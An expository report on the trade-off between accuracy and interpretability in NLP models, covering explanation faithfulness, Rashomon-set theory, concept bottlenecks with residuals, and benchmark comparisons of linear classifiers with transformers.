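# The trade-off between performance and interpretability in NLP architectures

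## What the trade-off is and what makes an architecture interpretable

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with text and speech, in tasks such as translation, question answering and sorting reviews. Its most accurate models are large neural networks, which make predictions using millions or billions of numerical parameters. A person can't tell what a single parameter means by looking at it. Some researchers instead build models that a person can follow, such as a classifier that adds up a visible score for each word. The trade-off between performance and interpretability is the idea that making a model easier to understand makes its predictions worse. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is and whether it can be avoided.

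The question matters most where a model helps to decide something about a person. The European Commission's *AI Act* page notes that in hiring and public benefits, it is hard to tell whether an applicant was treated unfairly if nobody can find out why the system decided as it did. European law already entitles some people to an explanation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a customer turned away by an Austrian mobile operator after an automated credit check must get an explanation that allows them to understand and challenge the decision. *Article 86*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain harmful decisions based on high-risk AI systems, with a start date of 2 August 2026. Whether anyone can use that right yet is unclear, because the European Union's *Regulation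 (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk to December 2027. Article 86 does not require any particular kind of model.

### A running example and the measures of performance

Suppose a classifier must label restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and one review reads "The food was cold but the staff were kind". The customer gave two stars out of five, so the correct label is negative. The sentence contains one complaint and one compliment, and the label depends on how much each counts.

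Accuracy is the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly. It can mislead when one label is rare. If 100 of 1,000 reviews are negative, a classifier that calls every review positive is 90% accurate and useless for finding complaints. The F1 score corrects for this by combining precision $P$ (the share of flagged reviews that really are negative) with recall $R$ (the share of negative reviews that the classifier flags):

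$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 100 of 1,000 reviews should be flagged, a classifier that flags 80, 60 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.67. Its accuracy is 94%, only four points above that of a classifier that flags nothing and has an F1 of zero. The size of the gap between two models therefore depends partly on the measure.

Language models need other measures, because they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and not a label. Their loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

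$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

If a model gives "kind" a probability of 5% after "The food was cold but the staff were", that token adds about 3.0 to the sum. Perplexity is $e^L$, so a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the same as for an even choice among 20 tokens. Lower is better for both, and a rise of 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about a tenth. Two models' figures are comparable only if both split the same text into the same tokens.

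### Opaque models and the computation path

The usual way to build the review classifier is to train a transformer further on labelled reviews. A transformer is a neural network that represents each token as a long list of numbers and repeatedly mixes these lists. The classifier returns "negative" and a probability. It is opaque because its parts have no meaning that a person can read directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts models that a company keeps secret as black boxes, however simple they are, but "opaque" here refers only to complexity.

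A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method, applied after training, to explain a model's prediction. LIME, one of the best-known methods, removes words from the input, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to those changes. For a model that classifies reviews by sentiment, the result might be a chart showing that "cold" moves the prediction towards negative and "kind" moves it towards positive.

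In an interpretable architecture, the explanation is part of the model. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this. The interpretable components must lie on the computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. For example, a classifier might first score the review for "food quality" and "friendly service" and then compute the label from those two scores. Raising the food score by hand can flip the label to positive, whereas editing the bar for "cold" in a LIME chart doesn't change the classifier's output.

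The test is necessary but not sufficient. Every unit in an ordinary transformer also lies on the computation path, and changing one can change the output, yet nobody would call the unit an explanation. The component must also mean something to the person examining it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be sparse or modular in structure while its features still mix several unrelated meanings.

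The faithfulness of an explanation is how far it matches what the model computed, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Suppose "but" occurred mostly in negative reviews in the training data, and the classifier learned to rely on it. An explanation that highlights "cold" would then be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would highlight "but", which would look odd but alert the developer to the flaw. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, describe a convincing explanation of an inaccurate or biased prediction as a possible worst case, because it creates unwarranted trust in the model. They also point out that the faithfulness of built-in explanations can be doubted. Several studies have questioned whether attention weights, the numbers a transformer uses to mix its tokens, reflect the reasons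 for a prediction, even though those weights are part of the computation.

### From word weights to opaque models

Between a fully readable model and an opaque one lies a range of designs, which the running example can illustrate in order:

- A linear model on words gives each word one weight and adds the weights up. With −1.5 for "cold", +1.1 for "kind" and zero for everything else, the review scores −0.4 and the label is negative.
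- An additive model replaces each fixed weight with a learned curve, so that a second "cold" need not count as much as the first, and some versions add terms for pairs of words. A decision tree sends the review through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether "cold" occurs.
- Some classifiers select a rationale, here perhaps "food was cold", and a second network labels the review from those words alone. Others compare the review with prototypes, such as a stored complaint about lukewarm soup, and label it by similarity.
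- A concept bottleneck scores the text on named concepts ("food quality: low", "friendly service: high") and computes the label from these scores and nothing else.
- A bottleneck with a residual has an unnamed channel beside the concepts, through which other information, about sarcasm for example, can reach the output. The channel is there to recover lost accuracy, and because of it the concept scores no longer account for the whole prediction.
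- A sparse transformer is a language model whose training forces most of its connections to zero. The remaining ones can form small circuits that a researcher can trace, though nobody names the units in advance.
- An ordinary transformer with a post-hoc explanation stands at the far end. The model stays as it was, and a method such as LIME supplies the account.

The order is rough. A rationale shows which words reached the second network but not how that network used them. A concept bottleneck usually has an opaque network between the text and the concept scores, so only the step from the scores to the prediction is readable. Interpretability also depends on a model's size. Luo and colleagues note that a linear model with a few non-zero weights is easier to understand than one with hundreds, and a model on words may have tens of thousands. Rudin cites the old psychological finding that people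 can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

### Whether interpretability has to cost performance

The common view is that constraining an architecture to make it interpretable lowers its performance, because the constraint rules out some ways of computing the label, and the best way may be among them. For example, "The staff were kind but the food was cold" has the same nine words as the running example, but it ends on the complaint, and many readers would take it as the harsher review. A linear model on single words gives both sentences the same score, whatever its weights. Designs further along the continuum can register word order but may lose other information. Gao and colleagues observe that a concept bottleneck may discard relevant information that its predefined concepts do not capture.

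Grote and Buchholz argue in *Shaking up the dogma* that a real trade-off exists only if the two aims cannot be satisfied together and the choice between them is hard, meaning that each option is better in some respect. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability meet these conditions. A theorem shows that certain statistical definitions of fairness conflict, but a comparable theorem for accuracy and interpretability is hard even to state because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. They also describe cases in which the choice is easy. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, serves mainly to supply accurate predictions for laboratories to check, so the more accurate model is the better choice.

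Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past convictions, where simple classifiers often match neural networks after good preprocessing. A related argument, named after the film *Rashomon*, is that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results led the team to errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these improved performance significantly. Benchmarks with fixed data can't measure that kind of gain, so they may understate the case for interpretable models.

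It is much less certain how far this applies to text. The grid data included free-text repair tickets, but the most accurate predictors used features that people had constructed over several rounds of work. A raw review does not come as a table, and its most obvious features, single words, lose the word order that "but" depends on for its effect. For images, Rudin makes the more modest claim that some forms of interpretability are possible without a loss of accuracy. Something similar may be true of text, but only measurements on text can establish whether it is.

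A third view is that developers can avoid the trade-off by taking the strongest opaque model and explaining it afterwards. Luo and colleagues note that methods applied after training generally leave the model's performance unchanged. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) used a language model to classify 2,000 papers on the interpretability of NLP models. They found that people outside NLP development favour two of these post-training methods, LIME and SHAP, the latter of which gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction. They suspect that the reason is easy-to-use software, and the methods' popularity is not evidence that their explanations are faithful to the model.

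Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model completely, because a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misrepresent how the model produces them. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal history alone, yet a second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well from race, because race correlates with the other two in the data. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first uses race.

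This objection applies most strongly to methods that build a substitute model. Researchers can also intervene on an opaque model's internal parts and measure how the output changes. Gao and colleagues credit this approach with more faithful explanations of those parts, though the results are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. An explanation can also be useful without being perfect. Whether the post-hoc route is the better choice depends on how its explanations compare with built-in ones in tests.

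### When a trade-off is sound

In this report, a trade-off is sound if the performance gap is small, the explanation is faithful, and people can use it. The performance gap is the difference in accuracy, F1 or loss between an interpretable model and an opaque one matched in size and training data. How small the gap must be depends on the use. For a service that labels 100,000 texts a month, losing one point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong labels a month, which hardly matters for restaurant reviews but might matter a great deal for medical notes.

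A model can do well on one of these counts and fail on another. A concept bottleneck may match the opaque model's accuracy because its "food quality" score also carries information about the service. This leakage makes the explanation false even though the label is correct. A restaurant manager may learn nothing from a circuit of forty unnamed units, even if it is entirely faithful. The same circuit might help a researcher repair the model, so the third condition always depends on the particular people and their task. Calderon and Reichart contrast a physician, who needs an explanation of the prediction for one patient, with a scientist, who benefits more from an account of the model's general behaviour.

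Researchers often picture the trade-off as a Pareto frontier, the curve of models that cannot gain performance without losing interpretability, or the reverse. Rudin criticises a well-known chart of this type from DARPA, the American defence research agency, because it was not based on data and its axes had no units. Accuracy has a unit, but for interpretability researchers mostly use stand-ins such as sparsity, which Gao and colleagues consider an unreliable guide to what people understand. The frontier therefore depends on the chosen measure, and a model that lies on it by one measure may fall well short by another.

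### The choice of comparison model

The measured gap also depends on which models are compared. Rudin asks whether it is fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. Comparing an interpretable model with an opaque one that is old, small or badly tuned can just as easily create the false impression that interpretability does not reduce performance.

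Suppose a team builds a concept bottleneck on top of RoBERTa, a transformer that Facebook released in 2019. The model reaches 92% accuracy on restaurant reviews with the bottleneck and 93% without it. This is a fair comparison, and it shows that the constraint lowers accuracy by one point. Now suppose an opaque model from 2026 reaches 97% on the same reviews. Someone who chooses the bottleneck model today gives up five points, even though the constraint accounts for only one of them. Grote and Buchholz similarly caution in a footnote that any statement about state-of-the-art performance depends on the benchmark and the date of the test.

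The team could rebuild its bottleneck on the 2026 model, but it can't infer the new gap from the old one. A stronger model might score the concepts more accurately, which would narrow the gap. But it might also pick up more subtleties that no concept on the list covers, so the bottleneck would discard more than before. The benchmark can hide a difference between models. If a few per cent of the star ratings contradict the text, all good models will score near the same ceiling, so a small gap there is weak evidence of a small gap on harder tasks.

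For language models, the problem is mostly scale. Gao and colleagues report that researchers have tested most interpretable architectures only at small or moderate sizes. The right way to measure how much performance an interpretable design loses is to compare it with an opaque model of the same size and training data, but both models may be far weaker than the ones people use.

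## What theory says about the cost of interpretability

Any measured gap depends on which models someone chose to compare, so measurements alone can't show whether a gap has to exist. Theory can answer part of that question, even though interpretability has no precise definition, as Grote and Buchholz point out. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) leave the definition open and assume only that someone has marked each available model as interpretable or not before seeing the training data. They then ask what happens to accuracy when the learning algorithm may choose only interpretable models.

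### Interpretability as a restriction on learning

The error of a trained classifier on new texts has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class $\mathcal H$ from which the algorithm chooses. The estimation error is whatever the trained model $\hat h$ adds to this because it learned from a limited sample and picked up some of its accidents:

$$\text{error}(\hat h)=\underbrace{\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\text{error}(h)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\text{error}(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\text{error}(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

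Restricting the class to interpretable models can never reduce the approximation error, because the full class already contains the best interpretable model. The restriction can still lower the estimation error, since a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. Suppose the best opaque classifier of restaurant reviews has an error rate of 3% and the best interpretable one 5%. With 500 labelled reviews, overfitting might add six points to the opaque model's error and two to the interpretable model's, for totals of 9% and 7%. With 500,000 reviews, overfitting almost vanishes, and the opaque model's error is about two points lower than the interpretable model's.

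Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur, so opposing published results need not contradict each other. The standard bound on overfitting scales roughly with $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how many different labellings the model class can produce. Once $m$ is far larger than $d$, restricting the class to interpretable models barely reduces overfitting, and any difference in approximation error appears in full in the total error.

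The small-data advantage may be weaker for text than this suggests. If the opaque class can reach an error near zero, its overfitting can shrink at the faster rate of $d/m$, which Dziugaite and colleagues note may cancel the benefit of the smaller class. The analysis does not model pretraining, and a pretrained transformer may overfit much less on 500 reviews than its size would imply.

### Why many good models make a simple one likely

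More data can't remove a difference in approximation error, so the crux is whether the interpretable class contains a model about as good as the best opaque one. The most developed case that it often does is the *Rashomon* argument, which starts from the number of good models. The statistician Leo Breiman called their abundance the Rashomon effect in 2001. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, work with a precise version. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the loss of model $f$ on the training data and $\hat f$ the model with the lowest loss in a class $\mathcal F$. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a margin $\theta$ of the best:

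$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\hat L(f)\le\hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

If the loss is the error rate, $\theta$ is 0.01, and the best classifier labels 94% of the training reviews correctly, the set contains every classifier that labels at least 93% correctly. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same idea to define the trade-off, which arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The accuracy a user then gives up is the price of interpretability.

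Semenova and colleagues first illustrate the idea with random draws. They treat a random sample from a class of 100,000 models as the "simple" class. If 1% of the models in the full class are close to the best, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with a probability of at least 99%, that its best member has a training loss close to the lowest possible in the full class. If only 0.1% are close to the best, the sample needs 5,156 models. Interpretable models are not chosen at random, so the main theorem replaces the random draw with a condition on how the simple models are spread through the full class.

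1. Take a simple class $\mathcal S$ inside the full class $\mathcal F$, and measure the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ, for example by the largest difference in the probability that they give to "negative".
2. Assume that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance $\delta$. This is the approximation condition.
3. Assume also that the loss changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two models. The simple neighbour of a good model then has a loss at most $K\delta$ higher. For the squared error of a predicted probability, $K$ is 2, so a $\delta$ of 0.01 adds at most 0.02.
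4. Choose as many models in the Rashomon set as possible such that any two are more than $2\delta$ apart. Their number is the packing number of the set. A ball of radius $\delta$ around one of them can't overlap with a ball around another.
5. Each ball contains a simple model, and no two balls can share one. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold the balls, it therefore contains at least as many simple models as its packing number.

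The number of good models matters because a larger set of them has room for more balls. The theorem also bounds the difference between these simple models' training and test losses, using the complexity of the simple class, not the full one. It requires a loss that varies smoothly with the predictions, which accuracy doesn't do, because a tiny change in a probability near 50% can flip the label.

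Models in the same Rashomon set can differ greatly in their internals, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful post-hoc explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the set. The paper proposes narrowing the set during training instead, though this alone does not guarantee that an accurate model remains.

### A good simple model can be hard to find

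The theorem shows that simple, accurate models exist when its conditions hold, but not how to train one. Semenova and colleagues point out that for several types of model, including rule lists and decision trees, finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which learning is hard only because the answer must take a readable form. The rules in their example have three alternatives, such as "flag the review if it contains *cold* and *food*, or *slow* and *service*, or *dirty* and *table*". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can reliably learn such a rule in polynomial time if it must return the answer in this form. Learning becomes feasible if the algorithm may instead return an equivalent list of conditions that must all hold, each of the type "*cold*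 or *slow* or *dirty*". That list can be long, since even 20 words give 64,000 possible conditions of this type, counting negated words and the order of the three parts. Because the list can classify every review exactly as the short rule does, requiring the short form doesn't affect the approximation error, but it makes learning intractable.

These are worst cases, and interpretable models can do better in practice. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman wrongly blamed decision trees for the weakness of his own algorithm, CART, which builds a tree by rules of thumb without searching for the best tree overall. Current algorithms find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even on large datasets. However, this success is on tabular data, and a faster search for trees does not produce good features from the raw text of a review.

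### Label noise and the size of the set

The argument would matter little if large Rashomon sets were rare, but Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy labels make them common. Labels are noisy when the same input can have different labels, as when two customers write the same sentence but one gives two stars and the other four.

Noise first raises the variance of the loss. A classifier that is wrong on 5% of clean labels has a variance of $0.05\times0.95$, or about 0.05. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the classifier disagrees with 23% of them and the variance rises to about 0.18. A higher variance permits a larger difference between the loss on new data, $L$, and the loss on the training data. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every model in the true Rashomon set $R$ (the one defined by loss on new data) satisfies

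$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\le\frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{|R|}{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{|R|}{\varepsilon}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $|R|$ the number of models in the set and $\sigma^2$ the highest variance among them. If $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.05 to 0.18 and the set stays the same size, the square-root term nearly doubles.

An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the overfitting and switch to a simpler class. A larger share of the models in a simpler class tends to perform close to the best. The team proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it on 19 datasets. When they simulated the analyst's choice on four datasets, the tree depth that performed best on held-out data fell as they added noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) repeats this argument and adds that models of very different complexity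 can then belong to the same large Rashomon set.

The weak point is that the share rises partly because the class has shrunk, and a larger share of a smaller class may still be fewer models. Semenova and colleagues therefore offer a shorter argument that does not depend on the analyst. They argue that as noise increases, the predictions of models in the set tend to differ more often. This suggests that the set has become more varied and could include simple models, but it doesn't prove that any have entered it.

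Rudin concludes from this work that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally do not occur together. For this to hold, the data must be noisy enough, and the simple functions must be able to represent the complex ones well enough. The New York grid data, on which the algorithms barely differed, seem to have met both conditions.

### Whether the argument carries over to text

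Rudin does not extend the argument to language. The 2025 paper classes natural language processing and computer vision as "non-noisy" problems, in which the input determines the label, and acknowledges that extremely complex neural networks dominate such problems. This division looks too coarse for text. Identifying the language of a document is close to noise-free, but star ratings are noisy because customers with the same experience give different scores. Predicting the next token is also noisy by Rudin's own definition, because many words can follow "The food was". Yet large networks dominate that task too, so noise alone cannot remove the trade-off.

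One reason is the amount of data. The square-root term in the bound shrinks as $n$ grows, so a thousandfold increase in examples makes it about 32 times smaller. A team with 500 noisy medical notes has good reason to prefer a simple model, while a developer who trains on billions of tokens sees far less overfitting and has little reason to choose a simpler model class.

The approximation condition is the larger obstacle. Suppose every good classifier gives "The food was cold but the staff were kind" a 60% probability of being negative, and 90% when the complaint comes last. A linear model on single words gives both versions the same probability, so on one of them it is at least 15 points away from every good classifier. $\delta$ is then at least 0.15, and even at 0.15 the theorem guarantees only that squared error rises by no more than 0.3, which is too loose to be useful. Averaging the distance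 over all reviews would give a smaller $\delta$ if such pairs are rare, but someone would have to measure how rare they are.

Known results about approximation do not help much either. Semenova and colleagues list several, including one for functions that are constant within each of $N$ regions, which is roughly what a decision tree computes. For smooth functions of $d$ variables, the error of such an approximation is at most proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving this bound takes four times as many regions with two variables and about a thousand times as many with ten. Transformers typically represent a text by hundreds of numbers, so the result doesn't guarantee that small trees on those numbers will succeed, though it doesn't rule it out.

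Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, and they suggest an indirect check. If many different algorithms perform similarly on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is worth the effort. They worked with 52 datasets from a public repository, mostly tabular. For text, the same check means comparing a word-count model and a transformer trained on the same task, so the theory gives a reason to run a benchmark but can't replace it.

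### What a list of concepts cannot carry

For a concept bottleneck, the approximation condition takes a more definite form: the concept scores must keep the information that the label depends on. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, express this with mutual information. $I(Y;C)$ is the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With $X$ for the input, $C$ for the concept scores, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $Y$ for the correct label,

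$$I(Y;\hat Y)\le I(Y;C)\le I(Y;X)$$

The model computes concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts. No computation can add information about the label that was not already in its input.

The right-hand inequality is strict when the text contains information about the label that the concepts don't, and the left-hand one is strict when the layer above the concepts can't compute the best prediction from them. Suppose a restaurant wants to find mixed reviews, in which exactly one of food and service was good. These two concepts determine the answer. But a linear layer adds up weighted scores and compares the total with a threshold, and no choice of weights gets all four combinations right. If the four are equally common, its accuracy is at most 75%. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*,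 use the same logical pattern to show that a readable layer can be too limited for a task even when the concepts below it are sufficient.

An example with 1,000 reviews shows how the right-hand inequality limits accuracy. In 850 of them, the food and service scores determine the label. In the other 150, the scores cancel out and the label depends on tone. Half of these 150 are sincere and positive, and half are sarcastic and negative. A model that uses only the two scores has to guess on these reviews, so it gets at most $850+75=925$ right on average, an accuracy of 92.5%. A model that also uses tone can get all 1,000 right. If positive and negative labels are equally common across all 1,000 reviews, the full text provides one bit of information about the label, while the food and service concepts provide 0.85 bits.

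Adding "tone" to the list of concepts closes the gap, provided that the model scores it correctly. The inequality therefore applies to a particular list of concepts rather than to all interpretable models. Longer lists are harder to make, because somebody must think of each concept, and harder for the user to read. The ceiling can also be used to detect leakage. If a model with only the two concepts scored 96% on a large sample of such reviews, its food and service scores would have to contain information about tone.

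This result is consistent with the Rashomon argument. With a margin of five points, the Rashomon set of the best opaque classifier contains no model limited to food and service, but it does contain one that also uses tone. Noise can also close the gap. If nothing in the text revealed how the 150 customers had voted, the opaque model would have to guess too, and both models would reach only 92.5%.

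A classifier can lose information without becoming less accurate. Suppose reviews with a certain pair of scores are negative 80% of the time when they are sincere and 60% when they are sarcastic. "Negative" is the better guess in both cases, so a classifier that ignores tone gives the same labels. But its probabilities are worse, which raises its loss. For the best possible predictor, the average rise in loss equals the information lost by using the concepts. People judge language models by their loss, so losing this information worsens their measured performance.

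### Adding a residual to recover the loss

Barbiero and colleagues accept the inequality for a pure concept bottleneck but call the trade-off "an artefact of model design", because a residual can supply what the concepts miss. In the simplest version, the model adds a readable part $F$, computed from the concept scores $c(x)$, to an opaque part $r$, computed from the whole input:

$$f(x)=F(c(x))+r(x)$$

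If a developer trains the two parts together, the residual may learn the task first and leave the concept part with little reason to improve. The first of two conditions, isolation, prevents this. It requires that training the full model and then switching off the residual gives the same concept part as training that part alone. To achieve it, the developer gives each part its own loss:

$$\mathcal L\big(F(c(x)),\,y\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal L\big(\mathrm{sg}[F(c(x))]+r(x),\,y\big)$$

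The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ passes the concept part's output forward but blocks the training signal from going back. The residual so learns to correct the concept part, while the concept part learns as if there were no residual.

The second condition, consistency, concerns what happens when a user edits a concept score. If $c'$ is the edited set of scores, the full model must respond by the same amount as the concept part would alone:

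$$f(c',x)-f(c,x)=F(c')-F(c)$$

Both sides are in logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The additive model above meets this condition because the edit doesn't change $r(x)$.

In the review "Lovely, cold soup again, but the waiter was kind", the food and service scores cancel out, so the concept part gives a logit of 0, or a 50% probability of "negative". The residual detects the sarcasm and adds 2, which raises the probability to 88%. If a user then changes the food score to "good", the logit falls by 1.5. The concept part alone would drop to 18% and classify the review as positive, but the full model drops only to 62% and still classifies it as negative. The edit has exactly the effect that consistency guarantees, but the label does not change because of the residual, which the concept scores do not show.

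The claim about an artefact is therefore half right. With a flexible enough residual, the model can represent anything an opaque model can. A developer can also extract the concept part intact, and a user can see how far the residual moved each prediction. But one of Barbiero and colleagues' premises is that fixing the concepts should fix the output, and only the concept part satisfies it. In the full model, two reviews with the same food and service scores can receive different labels. In the count of 1,000 reviews, the residual supplies the 75 additional correct labels, which the concepts do not explain.

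Debot and Marra propose measuring this dependence directly, as the share of inputs whose label stays the same when the residual is off. The example scores 92.5%, but real models can score much lower. Debot and Marra ran experiments on images of faces and handwritten digits, but not on text. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the residual, even on a task for which the concepts were sufficient. Penalizing that reliance reduced it. In one comparison on faces, the penalty moved most of the weight back to named concepts and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

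Isolation protects the concept part from being neglected in training, but neither condition limits how much the residual contributes. Barbiero and colleagues even let their residual reuse information that the concepts already carry. In their small language models, a version with only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the opaque model, so a residual that closes such a gap must contribute much of the prediction.

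## Benchmark comparisons with linear models, additive models and trees

To find out how much accuracy a simple model gives up on text, researchers usually compare a transformer with a linear classifier.

### How a linear classifier scores a review

A linear classifier treats a text as a bag of words and ignores their order. Suvanto (2025), in *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, writes the score of a text as

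$$s=\alpha+\sum_{i=1}^{V}w_i f_i$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $f_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ in the text, $w_i$ is its learned weight and $\alpha$ is a constant. The label is positive if $s$ is zero or higher. With invented weights, the running example scores −0.4 and the label is negative:

| Constant | the (twice) | food | was | cold | but | staff | were | kind | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
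| +0.3 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

Logistic regression, a common version, converts this score into a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.4})$, or 40%, for "positive". The table contains the whole computation, so the explanation is faithful. A developer can also see from it that the label depends on "but", a word that expresses no opinion, because setting its weight to zero raises the sum to 0 and flips the label.

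Most systems refine the counts. TF-IDF gives less weight to words that occur in many documents, such as "the". Some classifiers also count pairs of neighbouring words, which restores a little word order. "Cold but" and "kind but" can then have different weights, so the two versions of the running example can get different scores.

Suvanto's classifier, which uses such word sequences, correctly labelled 92.5% of film reviews from IMDB. Older methods scored 87% to 91% on the same reviews, and neural networks scored 86% to 96.5%. Suvanto gained three percentage points by using more than 20 million additional training items from Rotten Tomatoes to make the classifier's list of weights much longer.

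### How the gap varies with the task

In *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025) trained twelve classifiers on 22 datasets and measured macro-F1, the average F1 score across labels. The selection below compares logistic regression on TF-IDF counts with RoBERTa and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, both of which they fine-tuned on each dataset.

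| Dataset and task | Words per text | Logistic regression | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOS-5736, scientific topics | 201 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups, forum topics | 96 | 89.4 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| AG News, news topics | 37 | 91.5 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Yelp, sentiment of reviews | 132 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| WebKB, types of web page | 209 | 71.4 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| SST2, sentiment of sentences | 19 | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
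| TREC, types of question | 10 | 68.7 | 95.5 | 96.1 |

Llama 3.1 scored about 11 points higher than logistic regression on average across all 22 datasets. The difference was zero on one set of news articles and 30 points on film-review sentences labelled with five grades of sentiment.

Yelp and SST2 both involve labeling text as positive or negative, but the gap is 4.5 points on Yelp and 17.4 on SST2. Length is a likely reason. A 130-word Yelp review tends to repeat its opinion, so one misleading word does little harm, while a 19-word SST2 sentence may contain only one or two words of opinion. The nine-word running example would then be among the hard cases. But the gap isn't always small on long texts, as WebKB shows.

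These figures don't isolate the performance lost by choosing an interpretable model, because RoBERTa and Llama 3.1 were pretrained on huge collections of text and logistic regression was not. Suvanto also warns that those collections may have included the test data, which would inflate the scores of large language models.

Linear models and transformers can both do much worse on texts from a new source. In *Baszta* (2026), a paper on classifying unsafe Polish text, logistic regression had a macro-F1 of 0.87 and the transformer HerBERT had 0.91. On texts from outside the training distribution, the scores fell to 0.46 and 0.50, so the gap between the models hardly changed.

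Developers can now also skip training and prompt a language model for the label. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) compares this approach, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, with two logistic regressions, one on TF-IDF counts and one on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The language model wrote these questions, revised them in response to classification errors and answered them for every text.

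On AG News, the language model's own labels were 89.7% accurate, against 81.3% for the ten questions and 80.0% for the word counts. On a task with seven emotions, the ten questions reached 41.0%, the language model 38.7% and the word counts 31.3%. Each test set had only 100 texts, so the lead on emotions is about two texts. The word-count model was trained on only 400 texts. Cunha and colleagues' logistic regression, trained on about 100,000 articles, scored 91.5 on AG News, slightly above the language model without training on the task.

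*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) covers a harder task, predicting which of two replies is more persuasive. A model with 29 readable features was right 62.6% of the time, about as often as one with 3,072 unnamed numerical features (61.6%). A language model that judged the replies directly was right 56.9% of the time, less often than a model that used only their length (59.3%). With 800 test pairs, the margins of error overlap.

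### Adding named features to the words

A linear classifier can use features other than words. *LinguaSynth* (Zhang and Mo, 2025) used logistic regression to sort the forum posts of 20 Newsgroups by topic. It started with 20,000 words as features, then added the frequencies of parts of speech, pairs of adjacent parts of speech, and counts of named people, places and organisations. It also added two kinds of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words (GloVe) or whole documents (Doc2Vec).

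Zhang and Mo's best version was 84.9% accurate, against 82.2% for the words alone. They call the model fully interpretable, but the features with individual meanings contributed little to this gain. Adding grammar and named entities to the words lowered accuracy slightly, to 82.0%. The two embeddings, whose 600 numbers have no individual meaning, raised it to 84.5%. Pairs of parts of speech then added 0.4 points, but only after a compression step that mixes the pairs together.

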